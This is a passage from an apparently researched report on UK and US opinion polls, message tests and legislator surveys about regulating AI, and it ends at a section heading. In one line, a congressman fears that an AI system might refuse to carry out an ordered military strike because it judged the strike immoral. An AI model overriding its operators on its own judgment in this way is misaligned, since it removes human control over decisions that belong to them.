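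Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, and existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity, came last. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest it did poorly because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate to a danger that nobody has experienced.

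Differences between the surveys may explain why this seems to contradict the British finding that safety worries people more than jobs. The American list had no message on fraud, which accounted for nearly half of the British safety total, and existential risk is a much more extreme idea than "unpredictable harms". The American survey also asked what would make people act, for example by signing a petition. Its focus groups complicate the American result, because people who cared about jobs rarely connected them with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

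The study has no control group, so it can rank the 18 messages but cannot show that even the top one works. The researchers also want to mobilise the public on AI risk, but this gives them no obvious reason to play down extinction, which they take seriously.

A British test had a similar result for long-term risk, with one difference. For *UK Compass*, the research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights surveyed 2,911 UK adults in December 2025, and YouGov collected the data. People listened to recordings of five arguments about AI policy and moved a dial between 0 and 100 to show how persuasive they found each one from moment to moment. Afterwards, they gave each recording a considered rating.

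An argument for paying artists and writers whose work AI companies use scored highest in the considered ratings, at 75.4. The argument for an independent regulator with the power to switch off unsafe systems scored 72.7, and the argument for giving workers a say in how employers use AI scored 72.2. The recording about runaway AI had the lowest dial score both after ten seconds (53.9) and at the end (66.1). In the focus groups, one participant compared fears of runaway AI to the Y2K scare, and another said that people could just pull out the plug.

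On reflection, however, most groups rated the argument about runaway AI much higher than they had while listening. The argument for innovation and growth had the best start of the five but ended with the lowest considered rating, 67.1, and Green voters gave it only 59.3. That fits the weak result for growth in February's experiment. The ratings also suggest that a warning about losing control of AI takes longer to persuade people than a complaint about unpaid artists does.

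*UK Compass* attributes the best scores to naming a culprit, a harm and a remedy. This is plausible, but the five recordings differ in subject, tone and wording, so they cannot show which feature mattered. The ratings also measure how persuasive people found each message, and a message can rate well without changing opinions, as the reassurance text did. Arguments about losing control are not always weak. In a separate comparison, arguments for regulation based on an AI takeover did slightly better than arguments about wealth among the most populist groups.

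Both surveys predate the events of summer 2026. The Opinium poll on Britons who cut back on AI after the warnings of September 2026 had no control group and relied on self-reports, which are not always accurate. It is still some evidence that the most serious warnings can reach the public when they come from insiders and there are examples in the news.

More recent American tests suggest that exaggeration hurts the case for AI too. In Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), respondents did not believe many of the miraculous health claims in a script written to represent techno-optimists. The British text promised more modest benefits, such as help with waiting lists, and nearly two-thirds of readers found it believable. Among the warnings Engagious tested, the claim that AI is dehumanising did well, slightly better with liberals, while conservatives worried more about China.

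A campaign that chooses the best wording may also be able to report a larger majority without gaining many new supporters. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, an advocacy group's poll of 1,007 likely American voters in June 2026, found that support for AI oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the framing, but supporters outnumbered opponents by at least five to two in every version.

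The evidence lacks an experiment that gives some people a warning, gives others nothing and then compares their views on regulation. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a randomised trial registered in June 2026, comes close. It assigns participants to one of three video conditions and measures their support for AI regulation and their expectations about work and income. The registration gives no results.

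### Stories, experts and lobbyists

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the largest experiment on legislators and AI. Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021, and randomly varied the content. Some offices received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others received expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only background on the think tank. All three kinds of email came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and the other about ethics and society.

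The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on the links, registrations for a webinar for legislators, and attendance at it. Compared with the control emails, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. (A later summary by Schiff and Schiff gives 30% for stories.) Stories were about as effective as expertise, even on a technical subject. The ethical version worked as well as the economic one, regardless of party.

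These increases are relative, so the absolute differences may be small. If 10 in every 100 offices had responded to the control email, for instance, a 34% rise would mean that 13 or 14 responded. Clicking on a link also shows interest rather than persuasion, and in many offices an assistant may have clicked. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how to get a legislator's attention than about how to win a vote.

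Who makes an argument may matter more than how they make it. *Limits of Lobbying* reports four field experiments in two American state legislatures, on subjects other than AI, in which three lobbyists gave legislators expert policy information. The researchers found no evidence that this changed the positions legislators took in public. The same kind of expertise did change those positions when it came from a member of the legislature's own staff. If MPs are as wary of lobbyists, a technology company with the right argument about the NHS may still need a doctor or a colleague of the MP to make it.

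Campaigners who warn about AI face the same problem. Leticia García Martínez describes how she deals with it in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). Between late 2024 and mid-May 2025, she briefed more than 70 British parliamentarians for ControlAI, a campaign group that wants binding limits on the most powerful AI systems. Just over a third of them, about 25, were MPs, and the rest were peers or members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

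She found that when she stated the danger in her own name, parliamentarians would ask "How so?" Showing them a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, signed by Nobel laureates and the heads of leading AI companies, and letting them read the names worked better. She also brought opinion polls and newspaper articles as proof that constituents cared, and compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which have to pass safety tests before the public uses them. Because parliamentarians must be able to repeat an argument to others, she favoured short phrases such as "grown, not built", which conveys that engineers do not program an AI system line by line.

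Some listeners suspected that technology executives talk about extinction to attract investors. One staff member thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and one parliamentarian trusted company boards to stop any dangerous project. Others doubted that a government that can't remove harmful videos from the internet could control something more powerful.

By García Martínez's count, one in three of the people she met publicly backed the campaign, which meant acknowledging that AI poses an extinction risk and calling for regulation of the most advanced systems. She is a campaigner reporting her own success. The parliamentarians had agreed to a meeting, so they were probably more interested than most, and there was no comparison group that received a different briefing or none. Adding a name to a statement is also easier than voting against the party whip. Still, anyone can check the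 support, which makes it stronger evidence than polite remarks at the end of a meeting.

Her experience seems at odds with the message tests, in which extinction was among the least effective themes. Length may explain part of the difference. The American respondents compared single messages, while a briefing lasted about 45 minutes and left time for questions. The British listeners also became more receptive to the argument about runaway AI once they had thought about it.

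She told readers on the forum LessWrong, where she posts as leticiagarcia (2025), that a politician's background, such as work on regulation or technical training, had usually mattered more than their party. Before the meetings, she had expected Labour and Conservative politicians to react differently. Yonder's survey of MPs also suggests that party makes little difference, since Labour and Conservative members made broadly similar choices from all three lists of arguments for AI.

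## What do other surveys of legislators show, and do legislators know what voters think?

Surveys in Britain and the United States suggest that politicians of different parties worry about much the same risks of AI but often disagree about how to regulate it. It is less clear whether they know what voters think, because none of the AI surveys described here reports politicians' estimates of voters' views. On other subjects, researchers in several countries have found that politicians often misjudge public opinion.

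### British MPs in 2023

YouGov surveyed 108 MPs online for Appraise, a network for people who work on AI policy, between 3 and 31 May 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. According to Carter, in *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?*, 44% felt more optimistic than pessimistic about AI, 27% felt more pessimistic than optimistic, and 29% were unsure. Only 23% of MPs felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society.

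Many of the optimists must have had reservations, because 63% of all MPs thought AI's impact would not be fairly distributed, and only 9% thought it would. Two-thirds were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content, and 46% with AI deciding credit scores and insurance premiums. Most (57%) were comfortable with AI filtering emails for spam and fraud.

The government of the day planned to have existing regulators govern AI, but few MPs trusted them to do it. Carter reports in *Only 6% of MPs Confident in Existing UK Regulators to Govern AI* that 69% of MPs lacked confidence in them. The parties hardly differed, with 7% of Conservative MPs and 6% of Labour MPs believing the regulators had the necessary skills.

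MPs may have been more hopeful than the public at that time. In October 2023, 48% of UK adults told Deltapoll that AI had more risks than benefits. But Deltapoll's question was different from the one MPs answered and came five months later, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The 2023 poll is now mainly a record of what MPs thought at the time, because about half of the MPs elected in July 2024 were new to the Commons and AI systems have become far more capable since. Yonder's January 2026 survey asked different questions, so it does not show whether MPs have grown more worried.

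### American officials agree more on risks than on remedies

In the largest of these surveys, *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) questioned 524 elected officials of American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and another 504 in spring 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two waves.

Across both waves, 83% of officials expected AI to increase surveillance between 2025 and 2050, 69% expected more misinformation and 64% expected weaker data security. Nearly half (48%) expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their community, while 17% expected it to add jobs. But 62% thought AI would increase innovation, and 51% thought it would improve local transport and infrastructure.

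Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to most questions about the effects of AI, but they differed over what government should do. Support for regulating AI rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats between the two waves, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The gap between the parties halved, from 32 points to 16. However, the difference between the two rises could have been due to chance, according to the researchers' statistical model, which used the full five-point scale of answers.

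Among all the officials, support rose from 56% to 74%. The release of ChatGPT is an obvious explanation, but the study cannot separate it from everything else that happened that year. The officials' expectations of particular harms did not change significantly. Their general outlook did darken, with the share who expected AI's overall effects by 2100 to be negative rising from 35% to 55%. (This question was also part of an experiment within the survey, so these figures need some care.)

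Majorities also supported several specific policies, including stricter data privacy rules (80%) and regulation to ensure AI systems are safe, robust and fair (72%). The exception was a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, which 58% opposed. Just over half of the officials did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, a result similar to that for British MPs in the same period.

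An earlier survey of state legislators showed a similar pattern. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports a survey of 129 state legislative offices from late 2021 to early 2022. Most respondents (65%) thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, and the parties did not differ significantly on this. But most Democrats preferred formal regulation, while most Republicans preferred lighter government oversight or leaving it to industry.

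The table compares the parties' answers in these two surveys and in two from 2026, discussed below.

| Who answered | View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| State legislators, 2021–22 | AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| State legislators, 2021–22 | Prefer formal regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Local officials, 2022 | Government should regulate AI | 75% | 43% |
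| Local officials, 2023 | Government should regulate AI | 84% | 68% |
| Ohio legislators, 2026 | The federal government should regulate AI | 73% | 28% |
| Congressional aides, early 2026 | Federal and state governments should both regulate AI | 57% | 57.5% |

Votes on bills also depended on the remedy, so a legislator can tell a pollster that AI has serious ethical risks and still oppose a bill to address them. Jacobson and colleagues describe how Illinois legislators from both parties voted in 2019 to make employers notify job applicants, and get their consent, before using AI to review their video interviews. In 2021 a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants. The same year, a Colorado law on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote.

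But tougher measures did not always split the parties. In 2022 some Colorado Republicans voted for limits on facial recognition, including a pause on new purchases by police and schools. Six academics had testified for that bill, whereas none had appeared at the insurance hearings. This fits the survey, in which legislators from both parties were about equally willing to listen to academics on AI ethics.

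### Newer American polls

Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) reports the newest and smallest poll of legislators, an anonymous survey on 2 March 2026 that 40 Ohio legislators answered. The published percentages exactly fit 15 Democrats and 25 Republicans, so 11 Democrats (73%) and seven Republicans (28%) wanted federal regulation. Ten Republicans preferred regulation by the states, and two wanted none. Overall, respondents saw AI as a useful way to save time, and only 10% saw it mainly as a threat to jobs.

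The parties looked much closer in a survey of congressional staff. HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reports that 57% of aides wanted a reasonable combination of federal and state rules, with almost no difference between the parties, while 37% wanted federal rules alone. The Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026) covered the same findings in February.

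Different answer options may explain much of the contrast with Ohio. The Ohio figures for each party add up to 100% without a mixture of federal and state rules, so the poll probably did not offer that option. The aides could choose a mixture, and the word "reasonable" may have made it more attractive. HillFaith does not say how many aides took part.

Other polls of congressional staff cover what they expect Congress to do. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill November 2025 Edition* (2025), 25% of 85 senior staff thought Congress was likely to override state AI rules in 2026 (38% of Republicans and 11% of Democrats). In April, 11% expected the current Congress to pass a federal framework for AI and 43% expected it to pass protections for children online, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). These are forecasts, so an aide who wants an AI law may still think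 it unlikely to pass.

The Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) describes a congressional subcommittee's discussion on 16 April 2026. One Democrat was alarmed that federal workers might be using chatbots to handle sensitive data. One Republican asked about fake pornography of real people, and another feared that an AI system might stop American forces from carrying out a lethal attack because it judged the attack immoral. Three speakers cannot represent Congress, but their examples show that legislators can have very different risks in mind when they discuss AI.

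### Why politicians are hard to poll

Few politicians answer surveys. Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators and got 129 responses (less than 2%). Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators. Pollsters can correct an imbalance between the parties by weighting, but they have no reliable way to correct the results if the legislators who respond are more interested in the subject than those who don't.

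Suppose, for example, that 10% of legislators care strongly about AI, and that 5% of that group answer a survey about it, compared with 1% of the others. For every 1,000 legislators surveyed, five from the first group and nine from the second would respond. About 36% of respondents would then care strongly about AI, more than three times the share among all legislators.

It is also not always clear who answered a survey of legislators, because the invitation usually reaches an office, where an assistant may fill in the form. Some polls, such as those by Punchbowl News, openly question staff, who can be well informed about what their employers will support. But staff do not stand for election, and the average congressional aide is only 27, according to the Institute for Family Studies.

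Politicians may also give their party's answer instead of their own. This is a particular problem with British ministers, who must defend government policy in public. Anonymity helps, but in a small sample a breakdown by party can make individuals easy to guess. If a party changes its position on AI, its MPs' answers may change at once even if their private opinions do not.

These polls are also slow. Savanta needed more than a month to question 100 MPs in autumn 2025, and nearly three months to question 40 members of the Scottish Parliament. In a period like September 2026, MPs who answered in the first week might have been reacting to different news from those who answered in the last.

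### Educated professionals as a substitute

Because legislators are hard to reach, researchers sometimes study other elites. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked people in seven countries to choose between proposals for regulating AI. They compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who had none of these.

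Both groups preferred proposals that put safety before innovation, but the effect was 8.5 percentage points weaker among the elite. The elite's preference for government control over control by technology companies was 8.6 points stronger than the other group's. If MPs resemble other well-paid professionals, they may be less cautious about AI than the people they represent but more willing to let government regulate it.

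There are two reasons to treat this result carefully. The researchers describe the comparison as exploratory and did not plan it before collecting the data. It also pools very different countries. Respondents in India and China had the weakest preferences for safety, and they were also more likely to have high incomes (48% in India and 35% in China) than respondents in Britain and the United States (about 13%). Part of the gap may therefore reflect differences between countries rather than between social groups. The description of the test does not mention an adjustment for this.

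An older American study found a similar difference between experts and the public. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 registered voters and 120 AI researchers about 18 possible harms. Voters generally considered the harms more likely and more serious than the researchers did, and were more likely to want slower development. But AI researchers are even less like legislators than well-paid professionals are, since many of them build AI.

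Legislators tend to be educated professionals, and this may matter more than their political experience. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, found that many differences in attitudes between elites and the public came from basic differences in who belongs to each group. But unlike lawyers or company directors, legislators need votes, answer to party whips and hear constituents' complaints every week. The British results also give no sign that MPs are less concerned about safety than the public. Teneo found that MPs chose safety arguments somewhat more often than the public did, although the MPs were judging what would persuade their colleagues.

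### How well do politicians know voters?

The best-known study of this question is *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (Broockman and Skovron, 2018). In 2012 and 2014, the researchers surveyed 3,765 American politicians, including legislators and candidates in state elections. They asked each politician what share of people in their district agreed with policies on nine issues, including gun control and same-sex marriage. They compared these guesses with estimates of actual opinion in each district, calculated from large national surveys.

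Politicians from both parties thought their constituents were more conservative than they were, and Republicans made larger errors. In an early analysis of the 2012 survey, conservative politicians overestimated support for conservative positions by more than 20 points on average. Candidates from different parties also gave different estimates for the same district, so differences between districts could not explain the gap between the parties. One possible cause is that Republican citizens had been especially likely to contact their legislators.

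Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2024) surveyed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland and found that, as in the United States, most overestimated how conservative the public was.

Other researchers emphasize the size of politicians' errors more than the direction. *Inaccurate Politicians* (Walgrave and colleagues, 2023), which studied the same four countries, found that politicians were hardly better than ordinary citizens at estimating public opinion. They also misjudged their own party's voters, so the idea that politicians listen to their supporters and ignore everyone else doesn't fully explain their errors.

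Politicians' guesses about public opinion can be unbiased on average and still be inaccurate. Suppose 60% of voters support a law, and half of the politicians guess 40% while the other half guess 80%. The average guess is right, but every politician is wrong by 20 points.

Furnas and LaPira (2024), in *The People Think What I Think*, found errors of this kind among people such as lobbyists, civil servants and journalists. These people tended to think the public agreed with them, the false-consensus effect again, and their guesses about public opinion did not lean consistently left or right. Since they do not stand for election, the result does not refute the earlier findings about politicians.

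Some errors may come from uncertainty rather than ideology. People who are unsure of a percentage often guess close to 50%, so if 80% of voters support a policy, cautious guesses will be too low. If that policy is liberal, politicians will seem to think voters are more conservative than they are.

These explanations lead to different expectations about AI. A belief that voters are conservative would have no obvious effect on how British MPs judge public opinion on regulating AI, because left and right are fairly close on the issue in Britain. The false-consensus effect would lead MPs to think that voters are about as worried about AI as they are themselves. Cautious guessing would lead MPs in general to underestimate support for any AI policy that a large majority of voters favours.

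The evidence is mixed on whether telling politicians what voters think helps. In a 2008 experiment in New Mexico, Butler and Nickerson sent a random selection of state legislators the results of a poll of their own districts about a tax rebate. Those legislators were more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wished. Kalla and Porter later invited 2,346 American legislators to use a website that showed opinion in their districts. Only 11% looked at it, and those who did were no more accurate about their constituents' opinions afterwards. García Martínez brings polls about AI to her meetings with British parliamentarians, so they probably do see the figures, but nobody has measured whether they remember them.

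### A test for MPs

Teneo came close to testing whether MPs understand public opinion on AI, but it published no predictions by MPs about the public. A survey that tested this would need four steps.

1. Ask about 2,000 adults whether they support a few specific policies, such as a legal requirement to test the most powerful AI systems before release.
2. In the same weeks, ask at least 100 MPs whether they support the same policies, in the same words.
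3. Ask those MPs to estimate what percentage of the public, of their own party's voters and of other MPs support each policy.
4. Subtract the true figures from the estimates. The average of the errors shows whether MPs lean in one direction, and the average size of the errors, ignoring plus and minus signs, shows how inaccurate they are.

The second step measures how much MPs and voters agree, and the third measures the gap between what voters think and what MPs believe voters think. Both matter because MPs may share voters' views without knowing it.

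A sample of 100 MPs would be large enough to detect a serious misperception. If MPs' guesses had a standard deviation of about 20 points, the margin of error on the average guess would be 1.96 × 20/√100, or 3.9 points. Correcting for the small size of the Commons reduces it to 3.6. An average error of 10 points would therefore be easy to detect, provided the MPs who answered were typical of the rest.

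Estimates for each constituency would be harder to check. A national sample of 2,000 contains only about three people per constituency, so researchers would need a much larger survey and a statistical model that combines it with census data.

The survey could also include an experiment. After the MPs have guessed, the pollster could show a random half of them the true figures, then ask all of them how much priority Parliament should give to an AI law. If the MPs who saw the figures gave it a higher priority, that would be evidence that MPs had been giving it a lower priority because they misjudged voters.

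## What do British voters want done about AI, and does it affect their vote?

Most British voters want stricter rules on AI, and a majority may want companies to pause or stop work on the most powerful systems. But there is little sign that this affects how they vote. Immigration, prices and the economy were still the top national worries in November 2026, and no British pollster appears to have published figures on which party voters trust most on AI.

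### What voters say they want

The Opinium poll that LBC published in late September 2026 found that 69% of UK adults wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less. It also found that 37% would pause development of the most powerful systems until stronger safeguards are in place, and 18% would stop it altogether. These were probably two answers to one question, in which case 55% wanted at least a pause. LBC gave no sample size, so readers cannot work out a margin of error. It published the poll a few weeks after researchers at Anthropic had warned that AI could kill everyone, but without the interview dates or question wording, readers cannot check whether the questions mentioned those warnings.

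Most British adults already favoured strict rules on AI in early 2025. TIME's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* reports a YouGov survey of 2,344 adults on 16 and 17 January that year. In it, 87% would back a law making developers prove that their systems are safe before release, and 60% would outlaw the development of "smarter-than-human" AI. Majorities also wanted to prohibit systems that can escape their environments (75%) or make themselves more powerful (63%). ControlAI, a campaign group that briefs parliamentarians, commissioned the survey. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) adds that 71% supported licences for AI developers and 76% supported monitoring large clusters of computers.

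Ipsos surveyed 3,727 adults between 30 May and 4 June 2025 for the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that wants Britain to adopt AI faster. *What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025) reports that 39% saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20% as an opportunity. According to MLex's *Twice as many in UK see AI as economic risk* (2025), 59% saw it as a risk to national security. These answers don't show which laws people wanted.

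| Date | What respondents considered | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | A law requiring proof of safety before release | 87% in favour | TIME |
| January 2025 | A ban on developing "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% in favour | TIME |
| May–June 2025 | AI's effect on the economy | 39% risk, 20% opportunity | Gilbert and Zandermann |
| September 2026 | The amount of regulation | 69% more, 6% less | LBC |
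| September 2026 | Development of the most powerful systems | 37% pause, 18% stop | LBC |

### Has demand for regulation grown?

The table shows support for a ban falling from 60% to 18% while the news about AI became more alarming, probably because the questions differed. The 2025 question appears to have asked only about a ban, whereas in September 2026 people who wanted to restrain AI companies could choose a pause, which is less drastic. The fall from 87% to 69% is no more meaningful, because one question was about a specific and reasonable-sounding law and the other was about regulation in general.

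Repeated questions are a better guide, and they show a slow rise in concern. In Deltapoll's surveys for King's College London, the share of adults who saw more benefits than risks fell from 38% in October 2023 to 34% in June 2026, while the share who saw more risks rose by four points. A British Social Attitudes report by Sippy and colleagues, published in July 2025, found that 72% of people would be more comfortable with AI if there were laws and regulations, up from 62% in 2023. Both changes came before the warnings of September 2026.

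Researchers also disagree about whether the public wants AI to slow down. Greenberg's *70% of UK Public Concerned About the Economic Impact of AI* quotes Elena Simperl of King's College London, who said of the university's April 2026 survey that the public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI" but wants it done better. The 55% who wanted a pause or a stop five months later suggest otherwise, as do the 60% who would have outlawed smarter-than-human AI in January 2025. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reports that a majority in the April survey backed close regulation of AI firms even if it slowed development. That result is stronger evidence than most because the question mentioned a downside.

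Mentioning a different downside can produce a different majority. Advanced Television's *Research* (2026) describes a Freshwater Strategy poll for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade body. Most voters said it would be concerning if the UK regulated AI more than other countries, potentially slowing innovation and driving companies abroad. Support for letting AI models learn from publicly available online content exceeded opposition by 14 points. Yet the argument for paying artists and writers was the highest-rated in the dial test. Someone could hold both views, but campaigners on either side of the copyright dispute can commission a poll that seems to settle it in their favour.

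### A choice between proposals

In ordinary polls, people can support safety without giving anything up. Lundgren and Tallberg's December 2025 survey instead used a conjoint experiment, in which people chose between proposals that varied randomly in several features at once. This lets researchers measure how much each feature affects people's choices.

1. The survey company Dynata recruited 14,239 adults in seven countries, 2,029 of them in the UK.
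2. Respondents read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in one of three fields: the workplace, policing or warfare.
3. They then saw two invented proposals for regulating AI in that field. Each aimed either to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or to strengthen innovation. Either governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply either nationally or internationally.
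4. Respondents chose one proposal and rated both. They did this three times for each field, making nine choices in all.

Across all seven countries, people chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%. This 12-point gap was roughly four times the size of the gaps on who should write the rules and where they should apply.

The 12-point gap understates how often respondents chose safety over innovation when the two proposals had different aims. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so those pairs could not give either aim an advantage. The whole gap therefore came from the other 57%. Respondents chose safety in about 60.5% of those pairs (50 + 6/0.57), a clear majority, and innovation in about four in ten.

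British respondents' average agreement that AI requires regulation was 5.54 out of 7, second only to China's 5.59. The effect of the safety aim was largest in Britain and Germany. British respondents also preferred governments to technology firms, and international rules to national ones. The preference for international rules may help explain the industry poll, since a voter who wants strict rules everywhere could reasonably object to Britain adopting them alone.

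The British sample has two weaknesses. About 38% of respondents failed a demanding test of whether they were reading the questions, although across the seven countries, people who passed had slightly stronger preferences. Only 3%, or about 60 people, had a low level of education, so the weighting counted some people up to 16 times. Lundgren and Tallberg got similar results without weights, which suggests that the preference for safety does not depend on these few people.

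Lundgren and Tallberg also sorted people into left and right by their views on income equality, public ownership and the responsibilities of government. Both sides preferred safety by similar margins. They had predicted that the left would be keener on government control, but found only a modest difference. These results combine all seven countries, so the gap in Britain could be larger. How risky and unpredictable people thought AI was, and how badly they expected it to affect them, mattered more. If those beliefs change with the news, demand for safety rules may change too.

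### Where political values matter

Sippy and colleagues found clear political differences over what AI should be used for. They compared left with right, and the most libertarian third of respondents (who put personal freedom first) with the most authoritarian third (who put social order first). The table shows each group's average score for five of the survey's eight uses, from −3 (all concern) to +3 (all benefit).

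| Use of AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting cancer risk | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Judging who will repay a loan | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Deciding who qualifies for welfare | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

People's views of cancer scans varied little with their politics, but their views of facial recognition and welfare decisions differed on both political dimensions. Left and right differed mostly in their concerns rather than their hopes. For example, 63% of the left-wing group feared that facial recognition would lead to false accusations, compared with 45% of the right-wing group. On robotic care assistants, 62% of the left and 44% of the right were concerned about job losses. Most of the political differences remained after the researchers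 allowed for age, income, education, ethnicity and digital skills, though they were generally small.

These findings are compatible with Lundgren and Tallberg's because a person can like a use of AI and still want rules for it. Two voters may disagree about whether the police should scan faces in a shopping street, but both can prefer rules that protect people from harm. They may even mean different things by safety, with one wanting protection from wrongful arrest and the other from criminals. Lundgren and Tallberg's proposals did not say which uses would become illegal, so neither voter would have had to give up anything they wanted.

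The British groups also differed on regulation. Laws would make 77% of libertarians more comfortable with AI, compared with 67% of authoritarians, a wider gap than the six points between left and right. Many of the uses that worry libertarians are by the state, which may explain why they are keener on laws. Income and digital skills were more closely related to views on regulation than political outlook was.

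The political gap also seems to widen when a rule affects jobs and profits. In the 11-country survey that Social Europe described, more than four in five people in the UK wanted an independent authority to regulate generative AI, which produces text and images. But across the 11 countries, people on the left wanted stricter rules for AI that replaces workers, and ideology predicted views on this more strongly than any other personal characteristic.

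### Voters of different parties

Few figures on what voters want done about AI are broken down by party, and the clearest are about a tax. YouGov's *How do Britons think AI will impact the UK* reports that 47% of Britons would support a tax on work done by AI instead of people, and 20% would oppose it. Support was between 55% and 58% among people who had voted Labour, Liberal Democrat or Green at the last election. Conservative voters supported the tax by 38% to 27%, and Reform UK voters by 34% to 31%.

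The tax had more supporters than opponents among voters of all five parties, but the differences between parties follow the usual divide over taxing business. They are therefore weak evidence of whether Reform UK and Green voters would disagree over safety tests for powerful models. About a third of Conservative and Reform UK voters took neither side, so their views may depend on what their parties say.

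### How much does AI matter to voters?

The Ipsos Issues Index is a standard measure of which issues the British public considers important. Each month, Ipsos asks roughly 1,000 adults "What do you see as the most/other important issues facing Britain today?" (Ipsos, *Issues Index*, 2026). In February 2026, the top five answers were immigration (41%), the economy (32%), the NHS (26%), inflation (21%) and lack of faith in politicians (17%) (Ipsos, *Immigration continues to be seen as the most important issue facing Britain*, 2026). AI was not among them, so at most about 17% of people can have named it.

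AI does not seem to have become a main concern in the autumn either. Fakti.bg's *Inflation equals immigration as the leading concern in the UK* reports that in November 2026, immigration and inflation tied for first place at 37%, ahead of the economy at 31%. Defence was also among the main concerns, at 18%, but the article does not mention AI. Concern about AI may still have risen from a low level. An increase from 2% to 8%, for example, would be large but would still leave AI far from the top.

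The cost of living was also the most commonly named priority in a Public First survey for Politico, described in Європейська правда's *Понад 50% британців бачать шанси лейбористів зберегти владу на наступних виборах* (2026). The survey polled 2,028 adults between 13 and 15 September, within a week of the Anthropic researcher's resignation, and 59% still named the cost of living.

Widespread worry about AI does not mean that voters consider it a top issue. Britain's statistics office, the ONS (2026), found in June 2026 that 81% of adults expected AI to make it harder to tell whether news is fake. That is slightly more than the 78% who called the NHS an important issue facing the country, but it doesn't show that AI matters more to voters than the NHS, because the 81% figure comes from a question that was already about AI.

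The importance voters attach to an issue can also change fast. In November 2021, while Glasgow hosted the COP26 climate summit, the share of people naming the environment in the Ipsos index rose by 16 points in a month to 40%, its highest ever. Labour and Conservative voters were equally concerned (Jersey Evening Post, *Environment moves to top of concerns for Britons amid Cop26 climate talks*, 2021). By February 2026, the environment was outside the top five. A summit or a serious accident could cause a similar rise in concern about AI, which might be just as brief.

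The trackers may also miss some concern about AI because people often worry about its effects rather than the technology itself. Someone who fears losing an office job to a chatbot may tell Ipsos that the main issue is unemployment. Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising*, published soon after Burnham became prime minister, reports that 54% of adults were worried about employment, up 13 points in a year. It also reports that one in three thought AI could put their job at risk. Voters with these worries might respond to a party's plans for work without thinking of them as AI policy.

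### Does AI change votes?

The closest thing to evidence that AI affects how people vote comes from the December 2025 survey that included the dial test. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report* found that voters leaving Labour were much more concerned about AI than those staying. They saw more risks, felt less protected and were more likely to think AI was moving too fast. Those who still trusted the state to act tended to move to the Greens, and those who did not tended to move to Reform UK.

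This pattern does not show that AI caused anyone to leave Labour. People who are short of money or have lost faith in the government may worry more about many things, including AI, and may also be more likely to change party. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to follow the same voters over time, or ask voters to choose between candidates whose AI policies vary at random. No British study of either kind appears to have been published.

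The survey also suggests that views on AI regulation are a poor guide to party choice. About 83% of British Asian respondents supported tougher rules, according to Eastern Eye's *Asians shift away from Labour as Greens emerge top choice, study finds*. Yet 24% backed the Greens, 18% Labour, 17% the Conservatives and 9% Reform UK, while 17% were undecided.

In the January 2025 poll reported by TIME, only 9% trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest when discussing AI regulation, but we cannot tell from this which party would gain. *Great public expectations* (Parker, 2025) points out that Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models before the 2024 election and had not proposed a bill 18 months after winning it. The delay could have damaged Labour's reputation on AI, if voters noticed. Labour's overall position improved during the summer of 2026, but it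 had just changed leader, so voting polls cannot show whether the delay reduced its support.

### Why popular rules win few votes

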